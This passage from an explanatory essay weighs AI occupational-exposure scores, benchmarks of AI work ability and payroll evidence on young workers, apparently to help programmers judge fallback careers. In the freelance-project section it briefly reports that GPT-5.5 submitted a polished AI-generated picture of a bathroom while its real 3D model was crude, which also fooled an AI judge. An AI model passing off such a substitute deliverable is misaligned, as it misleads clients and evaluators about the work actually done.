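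For choosing a fallback, how occupations rank matters more than their average score. If one model gave every occupation half the score that another did, both sets of scores would still lead to the same choice of career. Yin says in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other". That is hard to reconcile with her later paper, Ogut and Yin (2026), *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, which compared scores from the same three models and the original GPT-4 and found a correlation above 0.88 between every pair.

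British evidence also suggests that the order is fairly stable. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) used nine AI models to rate 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of occupations. It counted a task as exposed if AI would save at least 25% of the time, and weighted each activity by how important workers said it was in their jobs. The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Switching between versions from the same company changed the ratings as much as switching companies did.

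But a high correlation can again come mostly from agreement that physical work has low exposure. Here are invented scores from two raters:

| Occupation | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Roofer | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Plumber | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Accountant | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Lawyer | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The correlation is 0.89, but a programmer choosing between accounting and law would get opposite advice from the two raters.

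Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower, according to Northwestern University. The models disagreed similarly about advertising managers and chief executives.

More specific questions may make scores more consistent between models. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink asked about eight separate features that make a task easy to practise, and the occupation scores from two other models correlated with the originals at about 0.97. Averaging also helps, and Henseke and colleagues estimate that using all nine models instead of one raises the reliability of the scores from 0.75 to 0.96. Neither method corrects a mistake that all the models share, such as overestimating how much time accountants spend on certain tasks.

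In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin recommends that researchers publish the range of plausible estimates instead of a single number. For a career changer, a fallback that every rater scores low is a better bet than one that only one rater scores low.

### Records of what people use AI for

Measures of *observed use* avoid some of this guesswork by using an AI company's records to estimate which tasks people bring to its product. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published one in March 2026. It covers work-related conversations with Claude and requests that other companies' software sends to Claude.

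Mouchel and colleagues explain that a task scores above zero only if at least 100 records match it and its rating from Eloundou and colleagues is at least 0.5. The score is then between 0.5 and 1, and is higher if people mostly hand the task over to Claude than if they mostly work on it with Claude. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the time each task takes.

An accountant might spend 30% of the week on reports that people hand over to Claude completely, 20% on tax questions that they work through with its help, and 50% on tasks with too few records to count. The score would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4.

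Microsoft researchers built a similar measure from conversations with Copilot, the company's AI assistant. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the measure matches conversations to general work activities, then links those activities to occupations. It also accounts for how often the AI succeeded and whether it helped with at least a moderate share of the activity, so a task that people often try with Copilot, without much success, should count for less.

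Measures based on observed use depend heavily on who the users are. *Who Uses AI?* reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise use. Food preparation workers are 8.8% of the workforce but account for only 0.7% of conversations. Copilot's users resemble the workforce more closely.

A large gap in observed use between programmers and accountants may exist only because accountants started later or use a specialised product whose records neither company sees. The gap therefore doesn't show that AI is that much better at programming. If late adoption is the only reason, the gap could close quickly once accounting firms buy the tools.

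One correction is to divide each occupation's score by how over-represented it is among users. Computer occupations' share of consumer conversations, for example, is about nine times their share of employment, so their score would shrink to about a ninth. If a government divided a retraining fund according to the uncorrected scores, 39% of the money would go to occupations that don't count as exposed under the corrected scores.

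But the correction probably goes too far. Programmers use Claude so much partly because it is very good at programming, and dividing by the number of programmers removes that information too. *Who Uses AI?* treats the corrected and uncorrected estimates as the ends of a range, which seems sensible.

Two other gaps are harder to correct. A copywriter who loses a job to AI stops using a chatbot for that job's tasks, so the records may show less use in the occupations where displacement has gone furthest. People also use AI for tasks when it can't halve the time they take. Mouchel and colleagues' calibrated index classes almost a quarter of the tasks with recorded Claude use as unexposed, mostly because they include some drafting or paperwork but most of the time goes to other work.

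Exposure scores agree quite well with Anthropic's measure of observed use, partly because that measure gives a zero to any task that the 2023 ratings class as unexposed. Across occupations, the 2023 ratings correlate with it at 0.64 when *d* is one half, and Mouchel and colleagues' uncalibrated index does so at 0.66. A 2024 survey that asked American workers whether they used AI at work provides a more independent test. Ogut and Yin compared the answers with their own combined exposure score in 333 occupations and found a rank correlation of only 0.28. A high exposure score is therefore weak evidence that people in an occupation had started using AI by 2024, let alone that employers needed fewer of them.

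### Exposure to AI, or just brain work?

*Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that high scores across accounting, law and programming are good evidence that knowledge workers would lose their jobs together. Rai built one index of how much cognitive ability an occupation needs and another of how much manual ability, without using any information about AI, and compared them with three exposure scores across 773 occupations.

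| Exposure score | Correlation with cognitive ability | Correlation with manual ability |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues (human abilities) | 0.85 | −0.91 |
| Eloundou and colleagues (GPT-4's task ratings) | 0.70 | −0.83 |

The third score, Webb's comparison of job tasks with AI patents, had a correlation of only 0.13 with cognitive ability. It was almost unrelated to the other two scores, which correlated at 0.86 with each other. Rai concludes that those two largely relabel cognitive work as exposure to AI.

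If he is right, high scores for both accountants and programmers add little to the observation that both jobs consist mostly of thinking. The scores are weak evidence that AI threatens all thinking jobs equally, because they would look much the same if AI were about to take over programming and then stall for twenty years. Agreement among several such scores doesn't help much either, since they may all be measuring the same thing.

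The claim could still be true. Language models work with words, numbers and code, so the amount of cognitive work in a job may be a good guide to what they can take over. Ogut and Yin interpret almost the same pattern this way. They combined 232 of O*NET's descriptions of skills, abilities and working conditions into a single scale, again without using any information about AI. This scale had a rank correlation of 0.87 with their combined exposure score, which they count as support for the score.

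Rai's figures for the 2023 ratings also don't support a conclusion as strong as his. A correlation of 0.70 means that differences in cognitive ability account for about half of the variation in those ratings (0.70² = 0.49). They account for about 72% of the variation in Felten and colleagues' score. The remaining variation could contain real information about which cognitive jobs AI can do, or it could be noise.

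Another of Rai's results suggests that the rest is not all noise. Better-paid occupations generally have higher exposure scores, but among occupations that need similar cognitive ability, the more exposed ones tend to pay less. So the scores do separate some thinking jobs from others, though not necessarily by risk.

Webb's score avoids the overlap with cognitive ability, but Rai points out that nobody has shown that it measures exposure to AI correctly, so it can't settle the question. The low correlations show only that a researcher can build an exposure score in which mental work doesn't rank highest.

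*Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief from the International Labour Organization (ILO), notes that earlier measures of computerisation and automation mostly identified lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs as exposed, while more recent ones identify analytical, administrative and managerial work. A young person who relied on the older measures might have left a routine job for one of the occupations that now score highest. The brief also warns that results vary widely with the method and that exposure differs a great deal within groups of occupations, so an average for "business and finance" may be a poor guide to any particular job.

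### Categories for planning a career

BLS released its own classification on 27 August 2026, partly to help people plan their careers. It rates the exposure of 831 occupations as low, moderate, high or very high.

The classification combines five existing measures. Three are theoretical: Felten and colleagues' score, Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and a set of ratings by an older OpenAI model that followed Eloundou and colleagues' method. The other two are Anthropic's and Microsoft's measures of observed use. On each measure, BLS ranked every occupation by the share of occupations that scored lower. For each occupation, it then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ranks, and used a computer program to group occupations with similar pairs of medians into the four categories.

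For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and observed ranks of 0.7 and 0.3 would enter the sorting as 0.8 and 0.5. Using ranks avoids the problem that some raters give much higher scores than others. But it also makes the categories purely relative, so they would stay the same if AI became twice as useful in every occupation.

The five measures are not fully independent, because three of them rely on the halving test from 2023, including Anthropic's, which uses the 2023 ratings as a filter. BLS warns that the theoretical measures assume AI no better than what existed by mid-2023. The AI company Cohere (2026) criticises the reuse of the 2023 scores more generally. It argues that the scores describe particular AI systems and a particular list of occupations at one moment, and that policy analyses often apply them well beyond those limits.

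Occupations in the same exposure category can have different job growth prospects. TechInformed reported that 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, have very high exposure. BLS expects employment of customer service representatives, who are in this group, to fall 5% by 2035, a loss of 141,800 jobs. It expects employment of web developers, who are also in the group, to grow by nearly 4%, slightly more than the 3.5% that its *Employment Projections* (2026) gives for all employment.

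The forecast for web developers shouldn't reassure anyone who expects AI to improve very quickly. BLS explains in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* that it assumes technology will progress at about its historical rate and adjusts for AI only where the evidence is convincing. It has made most of those adjustments in computing, the arts and media, business administration and law. So the agency expects AI's effects to be concentrated in programming and several of programmers' usual fallback careers, but its forecasts don't cover a case where AI displaces nearly all programmers.

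A programmer could use the categories to find work that differs from programming, but not to choose among the 206 occupations in the top category. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* that plumbers rank near the bottom of several measures. He describes them as less exposed rather than immune, because software could take over a plumber's paperwork and planning long before a robot could fix the pipes. If a plumber employs someone to do the paperwork, that person's job would be at risk first.

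## Whether skill at programming carries over to other work

Exposure scores mostly record opinions about what AI could do. Researchers also test AI models on real work and repeat the tests as new models come out. The results give some idea of how closely gains in other fields have followed gains in programming.

### Progress at code

The best-known measure for code is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means the time a skilled person needs, however long the AI takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them automatically. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the same tasks as fast as they can. It then fits a curve to each model's results, roughly of the form

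*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a sixteen-hour one.

These are averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but it always solved a third of the tasks of roughly that length and never solved another third.

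| Date | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best model at the time | About 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new and harder tasks | Up to 27 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The last two rows suggest a slower pace of about eight months, with an increase from 12 hours to 27 in nine months, but METR changed the tasks in between. The 12-hour figure was also very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide partly because the old set had so few long tasks.

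*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's figures are therefore a better guide to how fast AI is improving than to how capable it is.

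METR (2026) studied how often AI-written code that passes automatic tests is also usable. It asked the maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes go in, to review AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half. This may slightly understate what AI agents can do, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to criticism.

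The coding company Cognition turned the maintainer's decision into a benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The marking combines hidden tests with a rubric written by maintainers, covering matters such as style and whether the change breaks anything else (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). In June 2026 the best model scored 13.4% on the hardest subset (Hyrax, *FrontierCode*, 2026). Cognition released version 2.0 in October, and in November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its Claude Fable 5.2. The tasks differ between versions, so the two scores don't show exactly how much models improved.

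### Freelance projects

The closest equivalent for other work is the Remote Labor Index, which Epoch AI describes as 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and software. Professionals spent over 6,000 hours on them, for more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 a project. An AI agent attempts the whole project, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

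| Date | Model | Score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Anthropic reported the last figure. Its table lists both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, so one model was far ahead of the others.

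Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. Scale Labs, which helped create the index, reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But nearly every project failed at first, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The figure is therefore little help in judging how consistent evaluators are now that many projects are borderline.

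Better tools explain some of the rise. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the mid-2026 agents could click and type in more than 30 professional programs and work on a project for up to 24 hours. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against the usual $50. An employer could buy all of this, so the scores are a fair measure of what AI could do, but the rise in scores probably overstates how much the models themselves improved.

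The same account compares three projects in detail:

- *A ring.* The client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked careless.
- *An animated advertisement for a tree-care company.* The newer models produced smoother movement and matched it better to the voiceover.
- *A floor plan and a bathroom design.* The plans became more accurate. GPT-5.5 submitted a handsome picture of the bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

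Fable 5's work would not have satisfied the client in any of the three cases. Models still could not do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Fable 5.2 has since scored more than two and a half times as high, so these examples probably already understate what AI can do.

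The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, when people had scored it at 6.3%. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to catch the fake bathroom, and AI was bad at operating that kind of software.

### Tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the office jobs that programmers consider as fallbacks. It has 1,320 tasks, 30 from each of 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. Typical products are legal briefs, slide decks and sales forecasts. Experts compare an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. Kahn reports that human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time on this test.

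Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that in September 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals in nearly every sector, and did best in retail, wholesale and government. Sectors are too broad to help much in choosing a fallback career, since lawyers, accountants and many software developers all work in professional services.

The type of file made a bigger difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 won 45% to 48% of comparisons on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, but 14% on plain text. Perhaps the experts liked its layouts, which plain text doesn't have, or perhaps the plain-text tasks were harder. If layout is the reason, the scores overstate AI's ability in occupations where the numbers matter more than their presentation.

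Recent results are harder to interpret because they compare AI models with one another and don't show how often any of them would beat a human professional such as an accountant. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks them on its own version of GDPval with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by two models at 1857 and 1856. A ten-point lead means winning about 51% of the time, so the three are practically equal.

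Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on work from its own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general ability.

### Estimating the lag

One could measure how far AI's ability in another field lags its ability at programming by comparing the dates when it reached the same level in each. This requires a scale that means the same thing in both fields.

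Acceptance rates look like a promising way to compare programming with freelance work, because FrontierCode and the Remote Labor Index both measure whether somebody would accept the work. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a gap of 7.8 points. The best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen from 15.8% to 41.3% in about five months, or 5.1 points a month. At that pace, it would reach 49.1% in about 1.5 months (7.8 / 5.1).

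That estimate is nearly useless because it depends on how hard Cognition chose to make its tasks. If it had chosen easier ones on which Fable 5.2 scored 80%, the same arithmetic would give a lag of seven and a half months. The Remote Labor Index also includes some software projects, so it doesn't measure only non-programming work. We can conclude little more than that both scores rose very fast during 2026, which is evidence against the idea that progress at programming doesn't carry over to other digital work.

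Human time seems a better scale because it can be compared across jobs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used it and found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels. In a preliminary version of the comparison, software, mathematics contests and science questions had roughly similar horizons. The horizon was about 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen, as most office workers do all day. Epoch AI's figures give a sense of how low that was. On a benchmark of simple computer tasks that took people a little under two minutes, people succeeded about 73% of the time and the best AI systems only a little over 40%.

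A hundredfold gap is about 6.6 doublings. Horizons were doubling every four to seven months at the time, so computer use was roughly 27 to 46 months behind software, assuming it improved at the same pace. This is the best estimate of a lag between fields that these tests allow, but it is from 2025 and covers one skill rather than a whole occupation. The gap may have narrowed since, though in mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety still considered computer use the agents' weakest skill.

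How long a task takes people isn't always a good measure of how hard it is for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that took people longer. In autumn 2025, Opus 4.1 nearly matched experts on GDPval's office tasks, which averaged seven hours, while GPT-5's time horizon for software was little more than two hours. This gap is more likely to reflect stricter grading of code than greater skill at office work. An expert may prefer a report despite a mistake in it, while one wrong line can make a program fail every test.

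Even within a single field, agents' performance on ordinary work also lags behind their performance on tidy tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well agents did on its own researchers' work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed without help 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. Their success rate ranged from 79% on checking training runs to about 25% on complex programming for *inference*, the running of a finished model.

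Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's results with the horizons expected from the models' general ability. For tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time, the expected horizon was 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's rate of one every 3.6 months. By this estimate, the models' performance on real research work was 18 months behind their performance on benchmarks, and Naam thinks the gap is growing. The expected horizons are themselves extrapolations, so the 18 months could easily be off by half a year.

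If AI needs another 18 months to get from a good test score to useful work in each field, programmers and accountants both keep their jobs longer than the scores suggest, but accountants gain no extra time over programmers.

According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the models' work on designing AI evaluations useful, but even there newer models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

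### A common cause or separate efforts

AI can improve in two fields together because companies build a better *base model*, the general model that underlies all of a product's uses, or because they pay for training data and graders in each field separately. The difference matters for choosing a fallback career, because in the second case AI improves in both fields together only if companies invest in both at the same time.

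Suppose a model scores 40 on code and 20 on law. A new base model raises the scores to 60 and 40. The company then trains it on thousands of legal memos that lawyers have marked, which raises law to 55 and leaves code at 60. Of the 35 points gained in law, 20 came from the new base model, which also improved code, and 15 came from the legal training. Without that training, the model would still have improved at law, but might not have become good enough for a firm to stop hiring paralegals.

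AI companies rarely publish figures that would allow this calculation, so the evidence is indirect. Wan and colleagues tested ten models on 143 kinds of work activity, using questions that real users had put to chatbots. The models ranked in a similar order on most activities, so a model that was better at programming tended to be better at advising or record-keeping too. One model, gpt-oss-120b, came first in 35 of the 37 activities that had a clear winner. A common cause would produce this pattern, but so would a company spending heavily on every field at once. The judge was also a language model, and it might have favored one model's style.

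The Remote Labor Index is somewhat stronger evidence. Ring designs, floor plans and animated advertisements all improved with the same new models, and it seems unlikely that anyone trained the models separately for each. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that 39.7% of the effort on AI benchmarks goes to areas such as mathematics and coding, although the related occupations make up only 3.5% of American jobs. If training has had a similar focus, much of the progress in other work was a by-product of training in those areas.

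Other results suggest that separate effort on each kind of task matters a lot. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools, and thinks this may be because recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on working without them. The data were thin, so Epoch could have missed a change. OpenAI's results, which range from 25% to 79%, are also hard to explain if a single general ability determines them all.

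Better base models seem to improve most digital work to some degree, which supports the engineer's 2023 claim that programming is connected to other desk jobs. But how soon AI becomes good enough at a field's work to affect hiring probably depends more on whether companies have invested in AI for that field. Accounting and law are likely to attract such investment because they are large and well paid, so neither is a very reassuring fallback.

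### Work the tests leave out

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the benchmarks GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, the last of which has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful. But the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't show that AI could do a whole profession's work.

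Tests of AI on work tasks don't measure continuing responsibility. They end when the AI hands in its work, but an accountant may have to explain a deduction to a tax inspector eighteen months later. As United Nations University points out, the Remote Labor Index also leaves out customer service, project management and anything else that requires live contact with people. It doesn't cover physical work either, so a score of 100% would be no evidence that AI could do an electrician's job and very little evidence that it could do a nurse's.

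The tests also understate what AI can do, because they usually allow only one attempt, whereas a manager can send a draft back with comments. An AI that fails on its first try might succeed on its third and still cost far less than a freelancer.

Most tests also leave out private context, which is what a person learns by working somewhere for years. For example, an accountant who has done a shop's books since 2015 knows why its stock figure jumps every March. METR's human testers had no such knowledge, so a two-hour task in METR's tests is one that a new employee or outside contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

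Private context may protect experienced accountants for years after AI can do well-defined accounting tasks. It would protect a programmer who retrains as an accountant much less, because the programmer would start the job without that context, as the AI would.

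## What has happened to employment in exposed occupations

If knowing a workplace well protects people from AI, employment should fall first among beginners. American payroll records show a pattern like this. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations has fallen, while the number of workers over 35 in those occupations has mostly grown. Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. How widely the fall has spread also matters for choosing a fallback, because accounting would look like a reasonable choice if only programmers had been affected.

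### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses the records of firms that were ADP customers every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and that employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure, using the ratings that Eloundou and colleagues got from GPT-4, and counts the workers of each age.

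Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the same exposed occupations rose by about 10%.

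Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. Young workers became less likely to leave their firms after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed jobs as in those with little exposure. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The 19% figure isn't comparable with the 16% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in November 2025. To get the earlier figure, they compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, so that a firm-wide hiring freeze would not be mistaken for an effect of AI. They have since found that such estimates are sensitive to how they process the data, so the 16% was less reliable than it seemed. By the simpler measure they now prefer, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and grew to 19% over the next eleven months.

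The decline continued into the summer of 2026. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that in July, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower than a year earlier, the 34th month in a row with an annual fall. ADP Research put the annual fall for June at 4.3%. In July, employment in these jobs was down 2.1% from a year earlier among people aged 26 to 30 and up 0.1% across all ages.

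ADP's customers include proportionally fewer very small firms and more manufacturers than the whole economy. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young workers' employment grew 2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, and the true difference could be zero. In the ADP records, the gap over the same period was 13 points.

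But most of that disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the government survey. Many programmers work in these industries, and many who retrained for other office work would end up there. The evidence is therefore fairly good for the industries a programmer would most likely consider, even though the national figure is doubtful.

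The US Census Bureau's working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates of the most AI-exposed majors. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. These figures are averages across exposed majors, so they don't show whether accounting graduates did as badly as computer science graduates.

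### Programmers and software developers

While the payroll study compares young workers in different occupations, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, examine whether the total number of people who write code has grown more slowly since ChatGPT's release. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, and counted people as "coders" if programming is an important skill in their occupation. There were about 5.8 million coders in late 2022, or 3.7% of all workers.

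The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, growth fell from about 6% a year to roughly zero.

Some of the slowdown might come from slower growth in the industries that employ coders. If software companies stop growing, they will hire fewer coders, but also fewer accountants and receptionists. To separate this effect from changes specific to coders, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if every industry had kept the same proportion of them. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 staff, including 100 coders, and grows to 1,100. At the same proportion, it would have 110 coders. If it has only 104, the missing six reflect something specific to coders.

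After ChatGPT's release, coder employment fell behind this benchmark by an extra 3.2 percentage points a year, or roughly 500,000 jobs over three years. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, since many of those people would have found other work and AI may have created jobs elsewhere. In most of the tests, occupations with little exposure to AI showed no such slowdown, which makes a general economic cause less likely, but the method can't rule out other changes that affected coders in particular. When Crane and Soto made their definition of a coder somewhat broader or narrower, about half of the results stopped being statistically significant.

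"Coder" here includes computer programmers and software developers, two occupations that people often confuse. In the 2022 survey, 0.29% of workers were officially classified as computer programmers (about 455,000 people) and 1.37% as software developers (about 2.2 million). The remaining coders include web developers, database administrators and some scientists. The slowdown remains when software developers are left out.

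Separate figures for programmers and software developers are a poor guide to AI's effects. Employment of programmers in the narrow sense has been declining for years, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, so a further fall could be a continuation of that trend. A company can also turn a programmer into a software developer by changing the job title. Comparing figures from different sources can mislead too. O*NET's count of 1.69 million software developers in 2024 is about half a million below the household survey's figure for 2022, but the two counts use different methods, and nothing in the payroll or survey trends suggests that half a million developers lost their jobs in between.

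Crane and Soto cite data from the job site Indeed showing that openings for software developers fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023. Openings were mostly flat from 2024 and had edged up by early 2026. Much of the fall came before AI could complete more than short programming tasks, which is one reason to look for other causes.

### What else changed in 2022

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make it less attractive to pay people now for products that will earn money later. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on developers' salaries this year and receive $1.2 million in five years. At an interest rate of 1%, that future income is worth about $1.14 million today, so the company hires the developers. At 6%, it is worth only about $0.90 million, so the company doesn't hire them.

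Technology companies had also hired very quickly during the pandemic, when people spent more time and money online. A company that already had more engineers than it had planned to have by 2022 could stop hiring until its planned headcount exceeded its actual one. A tax change that took effect in 2022 also made American firms deduct the cost of developing software over five years instead of all at once, which made developers more expensive to employ in the short run.

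Any of these could hurt the young most. The 22-to-25 age group spans only four years, so a firm that hired nobody would have no workers of that age four years later, even if it never dismissed anyone. It would still have nearly as many 35- to 49-year-olds as before. We would therefore expect a hiring freeze, whatever its cause, to reduce employment among young workers much more than among older ones.

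*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* presents the main evidence that other forces were already hurting exposed occupations before ChatGPT's release. Frank and his co-authors used monthly unemployment insurance records up to October 2025 to estimate the risk that people in 22 broad occupational groups were claiming benefits. This risk is normally much lower in exposed occupations than in construction, for example. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and was gone in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. But the risk in exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's release instead of rising faster. Once the researchers took interest rates into account, exposure to AI after the release explained almost none of the remaining variation.

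GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, became publicly available in June 2022, so it might have affected programmers before ChatGPT did. But it could hardly have affected legal or office workers, whose risk also rose early.

Unemployment claims are a poor measure of how beginners fared, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim. So the same researchers also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to get the most exposed jobs, and this gap also appeared before ChatGPT. They were also less likely to get well-paid jobs in general, which suggests that the wider graduate job market had weakened.

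Brynjolfsson and colleagues have replied to most of this. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they write that the decline in exposed jobs becomes significant only in 2024 once they control for what happened at each firm, and they agree that the earlier declines probably had other causes, at least in part. The gap Crane and Soto found for coders also widened noticeably only in mid-2024, although a formal test dated the break to June 2022.

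Their reply on over-hiring is stronger. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022. The other 17 took relative employment well below its level in 2018 and 2019, whereas a correction for over-hiring should have stopped near that level.

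They found that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others, and that adjusting for this sensitivity left their estimate practically unchanged. This is limited evidence because the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how rising rates affect software companies. A stronger argument against interest rates as the explanation is that rates stopped rising and then fell, while the gap for young workers kept growing until at least June 2026.

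Education is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the relative fall in employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank from 18 points to 9 in one sample and from 19 to 6 in a larger one. This adjustment wrongly removes part of AI's effect if AI is especially good at what people learn in college. But if the market for graduates weakened for some other reason, the adjustment is right and the original estimate is too high. The Frank paper takes the second view, and its LinkedIn results support it, but they don't show what happened after 2024.

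The same paper found that graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed skills found work slightly faster after ChatGPT than other graduates did. This and the Census Bureau's finding can both be true, because the Census paper compares majors, while the LinkedIn analysis compares graduates within the same broad field. Computer science graduates could do worse than nursing graduates even if those from more technical computer science programmes did better than other computer science graduates. The effects in the LinkedIn analysis are small.

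Most likely, interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom started the decline, and AI has helped prolong it since about 2024. The evidence for AI's role is still indirect. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause. Danish data linking surveys of chatbot use to workers' earnings show no measurable effect on pay, even in workplaces where nearly everyone uses chatbots.

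### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

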